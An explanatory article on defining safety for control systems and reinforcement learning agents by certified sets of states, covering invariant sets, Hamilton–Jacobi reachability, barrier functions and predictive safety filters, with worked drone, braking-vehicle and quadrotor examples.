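# Defining safety by a certified set of states in control and reinforcement learning

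## Safety as a set of certified states

One way to keep a self-driving car, a drone or another automatic system safe is to allow it only into certified states. These are situations from which somebody has shown that the system can do its job safely. Another approach is to list the unacceptable states, such as a collision, and allow all others. Control theory, the branch of engineering that designs feedback rules for machines, has long used certified states. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, have adopted the method because a learner that tries things at random will sooner or later try something disastrous.

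### States, policies and disturbances

The *state* of a system is everything about it and its surroundings that a model needs in order to predict what happens next. For a car following another car, the state includes the speeds of both cars and the gap between them, since a ten-metre gap that is comfortable in a car park is alarming on a motorway. A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action from the current state, such as a hand-designed controller or a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe this training as a loop. At each step the program, called the agent, observes the state, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Over time it learns the policy that collects the most reward.

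The action alone does not settle the next state. Wind, motor wear, other drivers and plain errors in the model all have a say, and control theorists put them together under the name *disturbance*: any influence that the policy does not choose. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, a review of methods for keeping robots safe, write

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, d_k),$$

where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ the action and $d_k$ the disturbance. The designer then has to commit to some view of what $d_k$ can be. The usual choices are a bounded set $D$ (gusts up to ten metres per second, say), with a demand for safety against every member of it, or a probability distribution, with a small tolerated chance of failure. A lot hangs on how big $D$ is. Hsu and colleagues mention the extreme case of a model in which the next state simply equals the disturbance. It fits any recorded history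 whatever, and nobody could certify anything useful with it.

The *failure set* $F$ contains the states that the system must never enter, such as a car being off the highway or a drone falling from the sky. The *constraint set* contains all other states, in which the system is breaking no rule at that moment.

Calling the constraint set safe is a mistake, because it can include states from which failure is unavoidable. A drone that is flying at a wall too fast to turn away is in the constraint set until it hits the wall, but it cannot stay there. *Human-AI Safety* (2024), a paper on applying control methods to conversational AI, treats this as the fundamental problem of the whole field, since an action that violates nothing now can lead to a state from which catastrophe is unavoidable. For a vehicle braking before a wall, simple physics gives the exact boundary between the states from which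 it can stop in time and those from which it can't. Papers differ in what they call a "safe set". Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, use the term for the states that break no rule now, while Hsu and colleagues reserve it for a set in which the system can avoid failure forever.

### Blacklists and whitelists

A blacklist permits whatever nobody has listed. A whitelist forbids whatever nobody has certified.

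Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, gives both versions for a car in traffic. The avoidance version forbids the car to get so close to the one in front that a sudden stop would make a collision inevitable. The containment version confines the car to states from which it can always stop in time, even if the car in front brakes as hard as it can. If an engineer could work out, for every possible state, whether failure was still avoidable, the two versions would be equivalent, because the forbidden states would be exactly those outside the permitted set.

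Nobody can analyse every state of a large system. A blacklist lets the system enter the unanalysed states, while a whitelist keeps it out of them. If the designer of a blacklist forgets a dangerous state, the system may drive into it. If the designer of a whitelist fails to certify a state that is in fact safe, the system takes a detour, brakes early or declines the job. This loss of performance, which control theorists call *conservatism*, can be large, but it doesn't hurt anyone.

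A whitelist's advantage over a blacklist covers only omissions. A state added to a whitelist because of a bug or a bad model is as dangerous as one left off a blacklist. The check that admits states must therefore err only toward rejection. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) builds this into its definitions, under which the verifier may reject a safe action but must never accept an unsafe one. The paper acknowledges that the verifier needs a model covering everything safety-relevant that the real system might do, and that this kind of guarantee is unavailable without one. An incomplete model that someone believes to be complete produces wrong whitelist entries without warning.

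The preference for refusal by default comes from computer security. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included "fail-safe defaults" among eight design principles for protecting stored information, crediting the idea to E. Glaser, who had suggested it in 1965. Under this principle, a program gets access to a file only if some rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that in a large system some files will have been given too little thought, so the system should refuse access to them by default. They added that a mistake in a rule that grants access tends to lock out a legitimate user, who soon notices, whereas a mistake in a rule that denies access tends to let an intruder in, which ordinary use of the system may never reveal.

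Default refusal is harder to apply to moving machines than to files. A computer can refuse to open a file without doing anything else, but a drone in mid-air that rejects one action must take another, and even hovering has consequences. Default refusal therefore works for a moving system only if every permitted state has at least one permitted action. Much of the mathematics below is meant to guarantee that such an action exists.

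*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for machine learning safety, describes a safety problem for learning agents, which have to explore by taking actions whose consequences they do not yet understand. Designers can hard-code safeguards, and the paper gives the example of a robot helicopter with an escape manoeuvre that takes over whenever the ground is too close. This works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. The paper argues that hard-coding against every possible failure is unlikely to be feasible for an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation.

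One of its proposed remedies is *bounded exploration*. If the designers know that part of the state space is safe, and that even the worst action inside it allows a recovery or does limited harm, the agent can explore freely there. For example, a quadcopter can explore high above the ground because a human or another policy will have time to rescue it. An agent with a model of the environment can also predict whether an action would take it outside the region. In a related proposal, a trusted policy sets the limits, so the quadcopter may dive as long as that policy can still pull it out. The region has to be a set of states that include speed as well as height, because a quadcopter at fifty metres may be falling too fast to rescue.

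A certified set of states still depends on a list of failures. Most methods for constructing the set start from constraints that a person wrote down, then work out the states from which the system can keep satisfying them. Certification therefore excludes states that look harmless but lead to a listed failure, but it does not identify failures that nobody listed. If the designers of a delivery drone list collisions but forget about noise over a hospital, the drone can hover over the hospital all night in a certified state.

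Hsu and colleagues make the same point when they answer the complaint that formal guarantees chase an impossible "absolute safety". They write that a guarantee states the conditions under which a system will avoid "a specified class of catastrophic failures", so someone has to specify that class. Krasowski finds this tedious in practice. People grasp "never collide" at once, but road safety also involves many traffic rules, and a careless formal version of even the collision rule can leave a car with nothing it can prove safe except standing still at the junction. Other failures are hard to write as a formula at all, such as a robot arm spilling the contents of a bag. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) handles this case by running the safety analysis inside a world model, a learned network that predicts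 what will happen in its own compressed description of the scene. The method still uses a failure set, but defines it within that compressed description.

A whitelist therefore protects well against ignorance of how the system moves, but much less well against ignorance of what people care about. One of the few exceptions is AI safety researcher Alex Turner's proposal to list the changes an agent may make to its surroundings. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez treat obeying given constraints and having the right objective as separate meanings of "safe" in reinforcement learning, and certified sets mostly help with the first.

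### The formal definition

Let $\varphi$ be the *deployment objective*, meaning whatever the system must be able to do from a state for that state to count as safe. It might be "never hit anything" or "get back to base". A set of states $W$ is safe for $\varphi$ if

$$\forall x_0 \in W \;\; \exists \pi \;\; \forall d_0, d_1, \ldots \in D: \quad (x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) \text{ satisfies } \varphi,$$

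where each next state is $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, \pi(x_k), d_k)$. In words: from every state in $W$, some policy achieves the objective whatever the allowed disturbances do. The order matters. The policy comes before the disturbances, so a single policy has to cope with all of them. It can react to a gust, because it reads the state at every step, but it cannot know about the gust beforehand.

For $W$ to be a *certified* set, someone must also have evidence that the formula holds for it. This evidence, called the *certificate*, can be a proof, a function that satisfies checked inequalities, a verified recovery plan or, more weakly, a statistical estimate. There is a largest set for which the formula holds, which Hsu and colleagues call the maximal safe set when the objective is never to fail. Engineers can usually certify only a smaller set.

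The definition above is not quite enough if the runtime rule is simply "stay in $W$". Suppose an engineer verifies a flight from point A to the base by way of point B, then adds A to the whitelist but not B. When the drone starts at A, the software checks the first leg of the route, finds that B is not on the whitelist, and forbids that leg, even though the engineer has proved that the drone can get home.

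To fix this, $W$ should include every state that the verified policy may pass through on the way, under every allowed disturbance. These states need no extra verification, since the rest of the plan is their certificate. If the objective depends on past states, as in "visit both delivery points, then return", the state must record which points the drone has already visited. Otherwise "the rest of the plan" is not well defined. Krasowski and colleagues note that safety work often adds dimensions to the state that ordinary control would leave out.

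When the objective is to stay out of $F$ for ever, the requirement takes a neat form:

$$W \cap F = \emptyset \quad\text{and}\quad \forall x \in W \;\; \exists u \;\; \forall d \in D: \; f(x,u,d) \in W.$$

No state in $W$ is a failure, and from each state in $W$ some action keeps the system in $W$ at the next step, whatever the disturbance. By induction, a system that starts in $W$ and always takes such an action never fails, so checking one step replaces checking infinitely many. A set with this one-step property is a *controlled invariant set* (strictly, a robust one, because of the disturbances).

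When the objective is to reach a goal, staying in $W$ keeps the goal reachable but does not guarantee that the system gets there. A robot on mains power could wander inside $W$ indefinitely. To ensure arrival, the designer needs an additional mechanism, such as a quantity that falls at every step towards the goal, or a trusted *backup policy* that takes over at some point and reaches the goal.

Yun and colleagues construct a safe set that contains the backup path from each of its states. They start with a small base set around a resting point, where a simple controller provably holds the system. They then use reinforcement learning to train a backup policy that steers the system back to this base. A state belongs to the safe set if a simulation of the backup policy from that state ends in the base after a fixed time $T$ and violates no safety constraint on the way. From the state reached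 after $t$ seconds on such a path, the backup policy reaches the base in the remaining $T-t$ seconds, and the simple controller can then hold the system there for another $t$ seconds. Every state on the path therefore passes the same test, so the whole path lies inside the set. The learned policy needs no separate proof, because the simulation tests what it does from each state. The argument requires dynamics that are known exactly and free of disturbance. A longer $T$ gives a larger set but more constraints to check. In their experiments, including one on a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, the method satisfied the safety constraints in every run.

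In *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) take the set of states that meet all specifications and assume that a safe action is always available from each of them. One way to satisfy this assumption is to use a robust controlled invariant set. An action is permitted if every possible next state is also in the set. To make the computation manageable, designers usually enclose the possible next states in a larger, simpler shape. This preserves safety but reduces the number of permitted actions, and if the shape is too loose, there may be none left.

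Control theorists usually call a certified set of states a *safe set* or an *invariant set*, and rarely a "whitelist". The *viability kernel*, a term from a branch of mathematics that dates from 1976, is the largest set of starting states from which at least one trajectory stays within the constraints forever. A *region of attraction* is the set of states from which a given policy brings the system to its target. Hsu and colleagues point out that this region is also a safe set if the system never leaves it under that policy and it does not overlap the failure set. At runtime, a *safety filter*, often called a *shield* in reinforcement learning, allows an action if it keeps the system in the certified set and otherwise substitutes another.

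How does a computer store such a set? Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, compare three answers. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability works backwards from the failures over a grid of states. It comes close to the largest possible set, at a cost that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A *barrier function* $b$ is cheaper. It marks the set as the states where $b(x) \geq 0$, and the filter accepts an action only if

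$$b(x_{k+1}) - b(x_k) \geq -\alpha(b(x_k)),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$ and $\alpha(r) \leq r$. With $\alpha(r) = 0.2r$, for instance, $b$ may lose at most a fifth of its value in a step, so it can shrink towards zero and never crosses it. The set tends to be smaller than the largest one, and a suitable $b$ is hard to find for complicated systems. A predictive safety filter stores no large set at all. At each step it searches for a backup trajectory into a small region that is already certified, and so moves the work from the design stage to the flight itself.

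### One drone, several certified sets

Whether a state belongs to the certified set, and so counts as safe, depends on the objective $\varphi$. Suppose a drone uses 10% of its battery per kilometre and is 3 km from base with 25% charge, and there is an open field 1 km away. If $\varphi$ is "land somewhere safe", the drone needs 10% to reach the field, so its state is in the set. If $\varphi$ is "return to base", it needs 30%, so the same state is outside the set.

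With $r$ for the distance to base in kilometres and $c$ for the charge in per cent, the set for returning is

$$W_{\text{return}} = \{(r,c) : c \geq 10r\}.$$

A drone in the set can return to base without leaving the set, because each kilometre towards base lowers both sides of the inequality by 10. Each kilometre outwards lowers the left side by 10 and raises the right side by 10, which reduces the margin by 20 points. A drone that leaves base fully charged can therefore fly 5 km out. It then needs all of its remaining 50% charge to return, so the filter allows only the straight route back. Disturbances shrink the set. For example, if a headwind can raise consumption to 12.5% per kilometre, a drone with 25% charge has to be within 2 km of base, compared with 2.5 km in still air.

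The example also shows a practical weakness of certifying for only one objective. A filter built around $W_{\text{return}}$ gives no guarantee for a drone at 3 km and 25%, even though the drone could land safely in a field below. A sensible design would keep the landing set as a fallback.

Researchers adjust $\varphi$ in both directions. Krasowski and colleagues observe that practitioners often settle for "legal" safety, which does not count unavoidable crashes caused by other road users against the vehicle. This enlarges the set, since hardly any position on a public road is safe from every possible driver. A time limit also enlarges the set. If the objective is to break no rule until a training episode ends, the last state only has to be outside the failure set, so a car that ends the episode at full speed a metre from a wall still counts as safe.

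The opposite danger is demanding too little of the machine. A robot that never moves will never bump into anything, so its collision-free resting positions form a valid safe set, but Hsu and colleagues note that some customers would return such a robot. They also recall prototype self-driving cars that failed to find a safe gap in moderately busy traffic and took the off-ramp instead.

Much of what goes by the name of safe reinforcement learning uses no certified set. It gives each bad state or action a cost $c(x_k,u_k)$ and trains the agent to collect reward while keeping the expected total within a budget $\ell$:

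$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k} c(x_k,u_k)\right] \leq \ell.$$

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez illustrate cumulative limits of this kind with an electric car that must not use more energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charger. Constraining only the average energy use gives a weak guarantee in this case. If the battery holds a 25% charge, and half of all trips use 18% and the rest use 30%, the mean of 24% satisfies the constraint, but the car runs out of charge on half of its trips.

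The approach has the advantage of needing no model of the system, and Krasowski and colleagues think it promising where unsafe actions do no major damage. But the agent can visit any state during training, and there is no formal guarantee afterwards. Probabilistic methods offer an intermediate guarantee by bounding the chance of ever failing. Hsu and colleagues consider that appropriate for a robot vacuum cleaner, where an occasional mishap is tolerable. They are more worried about cars, because many of the worst events on the road are rare and a statistical assessment can miss them.

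## Stopping before a wall with a known model

A vehicle driving straight at a wall is about the simplest system in which a state can break no rule and still be doomed. Its state consists of two numbers: the distance $p$ to the wall in metres, and the velocity $v$, which is negative when the vehicle moves towards the wall. The policy chooses the acceleration $u$, up to a limit $u_{\max}$ in either direction:

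$$\dot p = v, \qquad \dot v = u, \qquad |u| \le u_{\max},$$

where a dot means a rate of change. Control theorists call this model the *double integrator*, because integrating the acceleration twice gives the position. The failure set is $p < 0$, and the deployment objective is never to enter it. With no disturbance and an exact model, a pencil is enough to find the largest certified set.

### The largest certified set

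The constraint set $p \ge 0$, the obvious candidate for the safe set, is not controlled invariant, because from any state with $p = 0$ and $v < 0$ the vehicle leaves the set whatever the policy does. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle that is just touching the wall while moving towards it at the speed of light. Its state satisfies $p \ge 0$ at that instant, but no brake of limited strength can keep it satisfied a moment later, even if the vehicle is moving at walking pace.

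Suppose instead that the vehicle approaches at velocity $v$ and brakes as hard as it can. Its velocity after $t$ seconds is $v + u_{\max}t$, which reaches zero at $t = |v|/u_{\max}$. By then it has covered $v^2/(2u_{\max})$ metres. This suggests the set

$$W^* = \{(p,v) : p \ge 0 \text{ if } v \ge 0, \;\; p \ge \tfrac{v^2}{2u_{\max}} \text{ if } v < 0\}.$$

$W^*$ is controlled invariant. The spare distance, $p - v^2/(2u_{\max})$, changes at the rate $v(1 - u/u_{\max})$, which is zero under full braking because the stopping distance then shrinks at the same rate as the gap to the wall. The vehicle therefore stops in front of the wall with its spare distance unchanged, and it can stay there.

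No set larger than $W^*$ is safe. Under any policy, the velocity after $t$ seconds is at most $v + u_{\max}t$, so the position at time $|v|/u_{\max}$ is at most $p - v^2/(2u_{\max})$. If an approaching vehicle starts outside $W^*$, this bound is negative, so the vehicle has hit the wall by then. $W^*$ is therefore the viability kernel of the constraint $p \ge 0$.

At $v = -10$ m/s with $u_{\max} = 5$ m/s², the boundary lies at $100/10 = 10$ m. A vehicle 12 m from the wall has 2 m to spare, so it can coast for 0.2 s before it must brake fully. If the policy accelerates the vehicle towards the wall instead, it must brake fully after only about 0.1 s, because the stopping distance grows while the gap shrinks.

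A smaller region inside $W^*$ can fail as a whitelist for the same reason the drone's list failed without point B. One example is the region of all states between 12 and 15 m from the wall with approach speeds up to 10 m/s. Every state in it allows a safe stop, but a vehicle at 12 m and 10 m/s leaves the region immediately. *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (2023) gives similar examples for the double integrator and constructs the smallest controlled invariant set that contains a given region.

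The boundary of the certified set depends on the objective. If the vehicle carries standing passengers and may brake at no more than 3 m/s², it needs $100/6 \approx 16.7$ m to stop from 10 m/s. The state at 12 m is no longer certified, even though full braking could still stop the vehicle before the wall. Like the drone's landing set, the set for full braking is worth keeping as a fallback.

The boundary also depends on $u_{\max}$, which varies with the road surface. If wet tarmac halves the available braking from 5 to 2.5 m/s², the stopping distance at 10 m/s doubles to 20 m, and the certified set wrongly includes states at that speed between 10 and 20 m from the wall. In *Braking within Barriers*, Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar (2025) study a harder case, in which the wheels on one side have less grip than those on the other. Braking each wheel as hard as its grip allows can spin the car, but braking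 both sides equally increases the stopping distance. Their controller keeps the car's rate of turn and sideways slip within safe bounds while it brakes. They tested it on a simulated four-wheel vehicle.

A bounded disturbance has a similar effect to weaker brakes. If a slope or a tailwind can push the vehicle towards the wall with up to 1 m/s², the policy can count on only 4 m/s² of deceleration, and the boundary at 10 m/s moves out to 12.5 m from the wall. The resulting safe set is the largest possible for this disturbance bound. If the real push is 1.5 m/s², the certificate no longer guarantees that a vehicle near the boundary can stop in time.

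### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

For most systems, the boundary has no known formula, so *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* computes it numerically. The method starts from a margin function $l(x)$, which is non-negative in the constraint set and negative in the failure set. For the vehicle, we can use $l = p$. The *value function* $V(x)$ is the smallest margin the system will ever have from state $x$ onwards, under the best policy and the worst-case disturbance.

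Without a disturbance, $V$ for an approaching vehicle is exactly the spare distance. At 12 m and 10 m/s, $V = 2$, so the vehicle can stop with 2 m to go. At 8 m, $V = -2$: the model leaves out the bricks, and the vehicle comes to rest 2 m behind the face of the wall. The sign tells whether the policy can avoid failure, and the certified set is the set where $V \ge 0$. The remaining states form what the literature calls the *backward reachable tube*, the states from which failure is unavoidable. (Papers disagree about which side the boundary belongs to.)

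A computer finds $V$ by working backwards from the failures. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives the rule for discrete time steps and no disturbance:

$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\, l(x),\; \max_{u} V\big(f(x,u)\big) \Big\}.$$

The value of a state is the smaller of its current margin and the best value the policy can reach in one step. The computer starts with $V = l$ everywhere and applies this rule repeatedly until the values stop changing. Each pass extends the wall's effect to states further from the crash. Stopping early would label some states safe even though a crash is unavoidable from them. For example, a braking vehicle that starts 8 m from the wall at 10 m/s is still half a metre short of it after one second, so calculating only one second ahead gives $V = 0.5$. Calculating two seconds ahead gives the correct value, $-2$.

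In continuous time the rule becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation:

$$\min\Big\{\, l(x) - V(x,t),\;\; \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_{u}\min_{d}\, \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d) \Big\} = 0.$$

Here $f$ gives the rate of change of the state. The first term keeps $V$ from exceeding the current margin. The second describes how $V$ changes in a two-player game where the policy pushes it up and the disturbance pushes it down.

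Solvers store $V$ at the points of a grid that covers the whole state space, so the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 31 points along each axis, the vehicle's two state variables need 961 points. Four variables need about 920,000, six need about 890 million, and a quadrotor model with ten needs about 800 trillion. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual limit at fewer than six variables. A coarser grid uses less memory but locates the boundary of the safe set less precisely, and a vehicle even a few centimetres past that boundary cannot stop before the wall.

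Once $V$ is known, the filter passes every action while $V > 0$. At $V = 0$, it applies the action that raises $V$ as fast as possible against the worst disturbance. The vehicle therefore drives without interference until it reaches the boundary, and then it brakes fully. This filter intervenes as rarely as possible, but the abrupt braking would be uncomfortable for passengers.

The argument also assumes that the filter can act at the exact moment $V$ reaches zero, but real controllers act at intervals. If the controller updates every half second, a vehicle coasting at 10 m/s that is 12 m from the wall at one update will be 7 m away at the next, which is too close to stop. Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, measured the effect of this delay with a simulated car moving at 0.3 m/s among four round obstacles. The main controller deliberately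 ignored the obstacles, so avoiding them depended entirely on the filter. With updates every 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, the ordinary filter kept the car safe in only 5 to 11 of 100 runs.

Borquez's remedy is to switch earlier. The method treats the doomed states as a new failure set and finds all states from which the system could enter it within one interval if the policy and the disturbance both pushed it in that direction. For the vehicle at 10 m/s with updates every 0.1 s, the filter must take over 12.05 m from the wall instead of 10 m. With updates every 0.5 s, it must take over at 21.25 m. In the simulations, this greatly raised the number of safe runs, to between 67 and 86 out of 100. The filter still does not guarantee safety, since at least 14 runs in 100 failed even with perfect sensing and an exact model. Borquez attributes the remaining collisions to the value function, which was still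 computed as if the safe policy could change its action continuously.

### Barrier functions and the smallest correction

In continuous time, a filter that uses a barrier function $h$, with $h \ge 0$ in the certified set, accepts an action if

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

The function $\alpha$ belongs to *class K*, meaning it is continuous and increases from $\alpha(0) = 0$, so the inequality does not allow $h$ to decrease at the edge of the set. For $h$ to be a valid barrier function, every state in the set must have an available action that satisfies the inequality.

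The obvious choice $h = p$ fails this test. Its rate of change, $\dot h = v$, does not contain the acceleration $u$, so the policy cannot affect the inequality at that instant. With $\alpha(h) = 2h$, a vehicle 5 m from the wall and approaching at 10 m/s just passes, since $-10 \ge -10$. A moment later it is closer to the wall and fails, and no action can correct this. A collision had been unavoidable since the vehicle passed the 10 m mark.

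*Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) uses the spare distance as the barrier instead: $h = p - v^2/(2u_{\max})$ for an approaching vehicle, and $h = p$ otherwise. Now $\dot h = v(1 - u/u_{\max})$ contains $u$, and full braking makes it zero, which always satisfies the inequality. With $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$, where the number $\gamma$ is called the gain, the condition on an approaching vehicle works out as

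$$u \;\ge\; u_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{\gamma h}{|v|}\right).$$

At 10 m/s with $u_{\max} = 5$ m/s², the gain has these effects:

| Gain $\gamma$ (per second) | Distance at which the filter first forbids coasting | Least braking allowed at 12 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 m | 4 m/s² |
| 2 | 15 m | 3 m/s² |
| 5 | 12 m | none |
| 20 | 10.5 m | none |

A low gain slows the vehicle early and gently, while a high gain behaves almost like the switching filter, which does not intervene until 10 m and then brakes fully. Because this $h$ is valid, any gain is safe if the controller can react continuously, so the gain can be chosen for comfort.

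The inequality leaves many permitted actions, and the usual filter picks the one closest to the policy's proposal $u_{\text{des}}$:

$$u^\star = \arg\min_{u} \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)), \;\; |u| \le u_{\max}.$$

With a gain of 1 at 12 m, the safety filter changes a proposal to coast into braking at 4 m/s² and leaves a proposal to brake at 4.5 m/s² unchanged. If the system's dynamics depend linearly on the action, finding the filtered action is a *quadratic program*, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly and reliably.

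Engineers can also start from $h = p$ and add a second inequality that brings in the acceleration. One such construction limits the approach speed to $\gamma p$, so the allowed speed falls in proportion to the remaining distance. Whether the certificate is true depends on the gain $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a vehicle at 10 m/s must be at least 20 m away, and holding it to the limit takes 5 m/s² of braking, the most the vehicle has. Higher speeds would require more, so the certificate also needs a speed cap of 10 m/s. With $\gamma = 2$, the rule permits 10 m/s at 5 m from the wall, where the vehicle can no longer avoid a crash.

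Kim tested this kind of construction on a simulated robot with a maximum acceleration of 5 m/s² among ten round obstacles, running 100 trials for each setting. The robot never collided at gains of 1 and 2, but at a gain of 5 it collided in 50% to 82% of trials, depending on the speed cap. A naive rule, which only required the robot's predicted position a couple of hundredths of a second ahead to be clear of obstacles, led to collisions in 87% to 93% of trials. Kim points out that although collisions prove a gain invalid, 100 trials without any are not proof that it is valid.

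The same naive rule caused no collisions on a robot without inertia, whose velocity the controller could set directly. Such a robot can stop instantly at any point, so the set $p \ge 0$ is controlled invariant for it. A demonstration on such a model is therefore weak evidence that a rule is safe on a machine that has to brake. Kim argues that published guarantees often assume a safe action exists when they should prove it.

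One way to prove it is to specify the action in advance. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* uses full braking as the backup policy and a stopped vehicle as the end state. The states from which this policy stops the vehicle without touching the wall are exactly those in $W^*$. The approach extends to systems for which nobody can write down $h$, because a computer can simulate the backup policy from the current state. Yun and colleagues use a similar approach with a learned backup policy.

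A limited simulation time or a small destination set can make the certified set much smaller than necessary. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) enlarges the certified set by first computing a bigger region from which the system can reach the original destination set. In a double-integrator test, the main controller kept pushing the system towards the forbidden side. The original filter began correcting the controller shortly after the start, while the filter with the larger set let it act for longer. Both filters obeyed the acceleration limit.

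For linear systems, Wabersich and colleagues turn any suitable invariant set into a barrier without searching for a formula. The set must be convex, meaning that it has no dents, and contain the system's resting point in its interior. They shrink the set towards the resting point until the current state lies on its edge. If the set is then 70% of its original size, the barrier's value is $h = 1 - 0.7 = 0.3$. A parameter $s$ sets the largest fraction of $h$ that the system may lose in one step. With $s = 1$ the filter only prevents the system from leaving the set, and smaller values make it act earlier and more smoothly.

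The filter ran on a real electric motor drive, where it had to keep currents within limits and deliver an answer every 150 microseconds. Solving the quadratic program in advance for all cases produced a table of 127 regions with a simple formula in each. The slowest possible lookup takes 28.04 microseconds. In a simulation of five linked pendulums with ten state variables, the method computed an invariant set in about a second, using shapes that take little computation to manipulate. A classical method that looks for the largest set had not finished after 24 hours. The speed depends on the linear model, so the method can't be applied directly to a skidding car or a tumbling drone.

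### Planning a stop at every step

At every step, a *predictive safety filter* solves

$$\min_{u_0,\ldots,u_{N-1}} \|u_0 - u_{\text{des}}\|^2$$

subject to the model $x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i)$, the constraints at every planned step, and the requirement that the final state $x_N$ lies in a small *terminal set* that is already certified. The filter applies only the first action, $u_0$, and then plans again. The later actions serve as proof that a way out exists.

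For the vehicle, the terminal set can consist of the states in which it is stopped in front of the wall. Suppose the filter plans in steps of 0.1 s and the policy always proposes to coast. When the vehicle is 12 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, the filter finds a plan that coasts for one step and then brakes for two seconds, stopping 1 m from the wall, so it lets the vehicle coast to 11 m. The next plan coasts to 10 m and stops at the wall, so the filter allows coasting again. At 10 m, no plan that begins with coasting can stop the vehicle in time, so the filter applies full braking at the boundary of $W^*$ without having stored that boundary.

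This result needs a planning horizon of at least 2.1 seconds. In one second, the brakes can reduce speed by only 5 m/s, so a filter with a one-second horizon finds no valid plan for a vehicle at 10 m/s, even a kilometre from the wall. A larger terminal set allows a shorter horizon. If the terminal set is $W^*$, one planned step is enough, but this requires computing $W^*$.

The filter must also have a valid plan at every step. Schoellig and colleagues note that a first valid plan guarantees later ones if the terminal set is controlled invariant. After the vehicle takes the first step of a plan, the remaining steps still bring it to a standstill, and the planner can add "stay stopped" at the end. The next step therefore always has a valid plan, provided the vehicle moves as the model predicts. To allow for disturbances, designers tighten the constraints in the plan, for instance by making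 the vehicle aim to stop half a metre short of the wall.

Replanning is convenient when the constraints change during operation, because each new plan uses the latest ones. *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) gives this as an advantage over barrier functions and Hamilton–Jacobi methods. The project used reinforcement learning to train a speed controller for a construction machine, entirely in a learned simulation and without regard to safety, then added a predictive safety filter. The filter predicts how the machine and its learned controller will move together, with a conservative margin for prediction error. The combination ran on the real loader in construction-site conditions. However, a plan made under the old constraints does not guarantee safety when new ones appear. If a person steps out 8 m in front of a vehicle moving at 10 m/s,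 no valid plan exists, so the guarantee covers this case only if it already allowed for someone stepping out.

This flexibility requires solving an optimisation problem at every step, which becomes hard when the dynamics are nonlinear. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces the computation by fixing the structure of the optimisation and learning its parameters from experience instead of deriving them from a model. On benchmark tasks, the learned filter needed far less computation per step than conventional predictive filters. The paper derives a sufficient condition for lasting safety but leaves uncertain dynamics and real machines to future work.

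### A quadrotor that learned to fly without hitting the floor

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, applied the Hamilton–Jacobi filter to a real quadrotor while it learned to fly up and down. Their model is the vehicle-and-wall model turned vertical. The state consists of altitude and vertical speed, and the action is the motor thrust. The altitude must stay between 0 and 2.8 m, so there is one wall below and another above. The model also includes gravity and an unknown force $d(x)$ that can vary with the state. A separate onboard controller kept the quadrotor from drifting sideways.

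In the first experiment, the learning algorithm had to find a controller that made the quadrotor alternate between hovering at 1.5 m and at 0.1 m. The quadrotor started in mid-air with all the controller's parameters at zero, so it fell at first. The safety filter assumed that the unknown force could change the acceleration by up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction. When the quadrotor reached the boundary of the certified set, the filter commanded full thrust and stopped its fall just above the floor. The filter and the learned controller then worked against each other for a while. After about 40 seconds, the learned controller made the quadrotor climb towards its target. The quadrotor never crashed, and after about 60 seconds it roughly followed the target, with the filter intervening only during steep descents.

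However, the filter slowed the learning. The algorithm learns from the results of its own commands, and it learns little about those commands from data collected while the filter overrides them. By preventing a poor policy's mistakes, a certified set therefore also prevents some of the experience that would correct the policy.

The second experiment updated the certified set from flight data. Fisac and colleagues compared the measured acceleration with the model's prediction and fitted the difference with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that estimates a value at every state and the uncertainty of that estimate. They used the 95% range as the new disturbance bound, solved the Hamilton–Jacobi equation again, and replaced the old set with the new one. A tighter bound gives a larger set, just as a smaller assumed tailwind lets the vehicle drive closer to the wall.

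The first update used only ten seconds of data and took about two seconds to compute. It produced a set that was too large, because the bound fitted to so little data was too narrow. The quadrotor soon measured forces close to the edge of this bound. A separate check detected this and switched control to the safe policy, which kept the quadrotor away from the floor. After 20 seconds of data, a second update produced a set larger than the cautious original but smaller than the first update's, and the quadrotor went back to following its target. The first update shows how learning from data can wrongly add states to the certified set.

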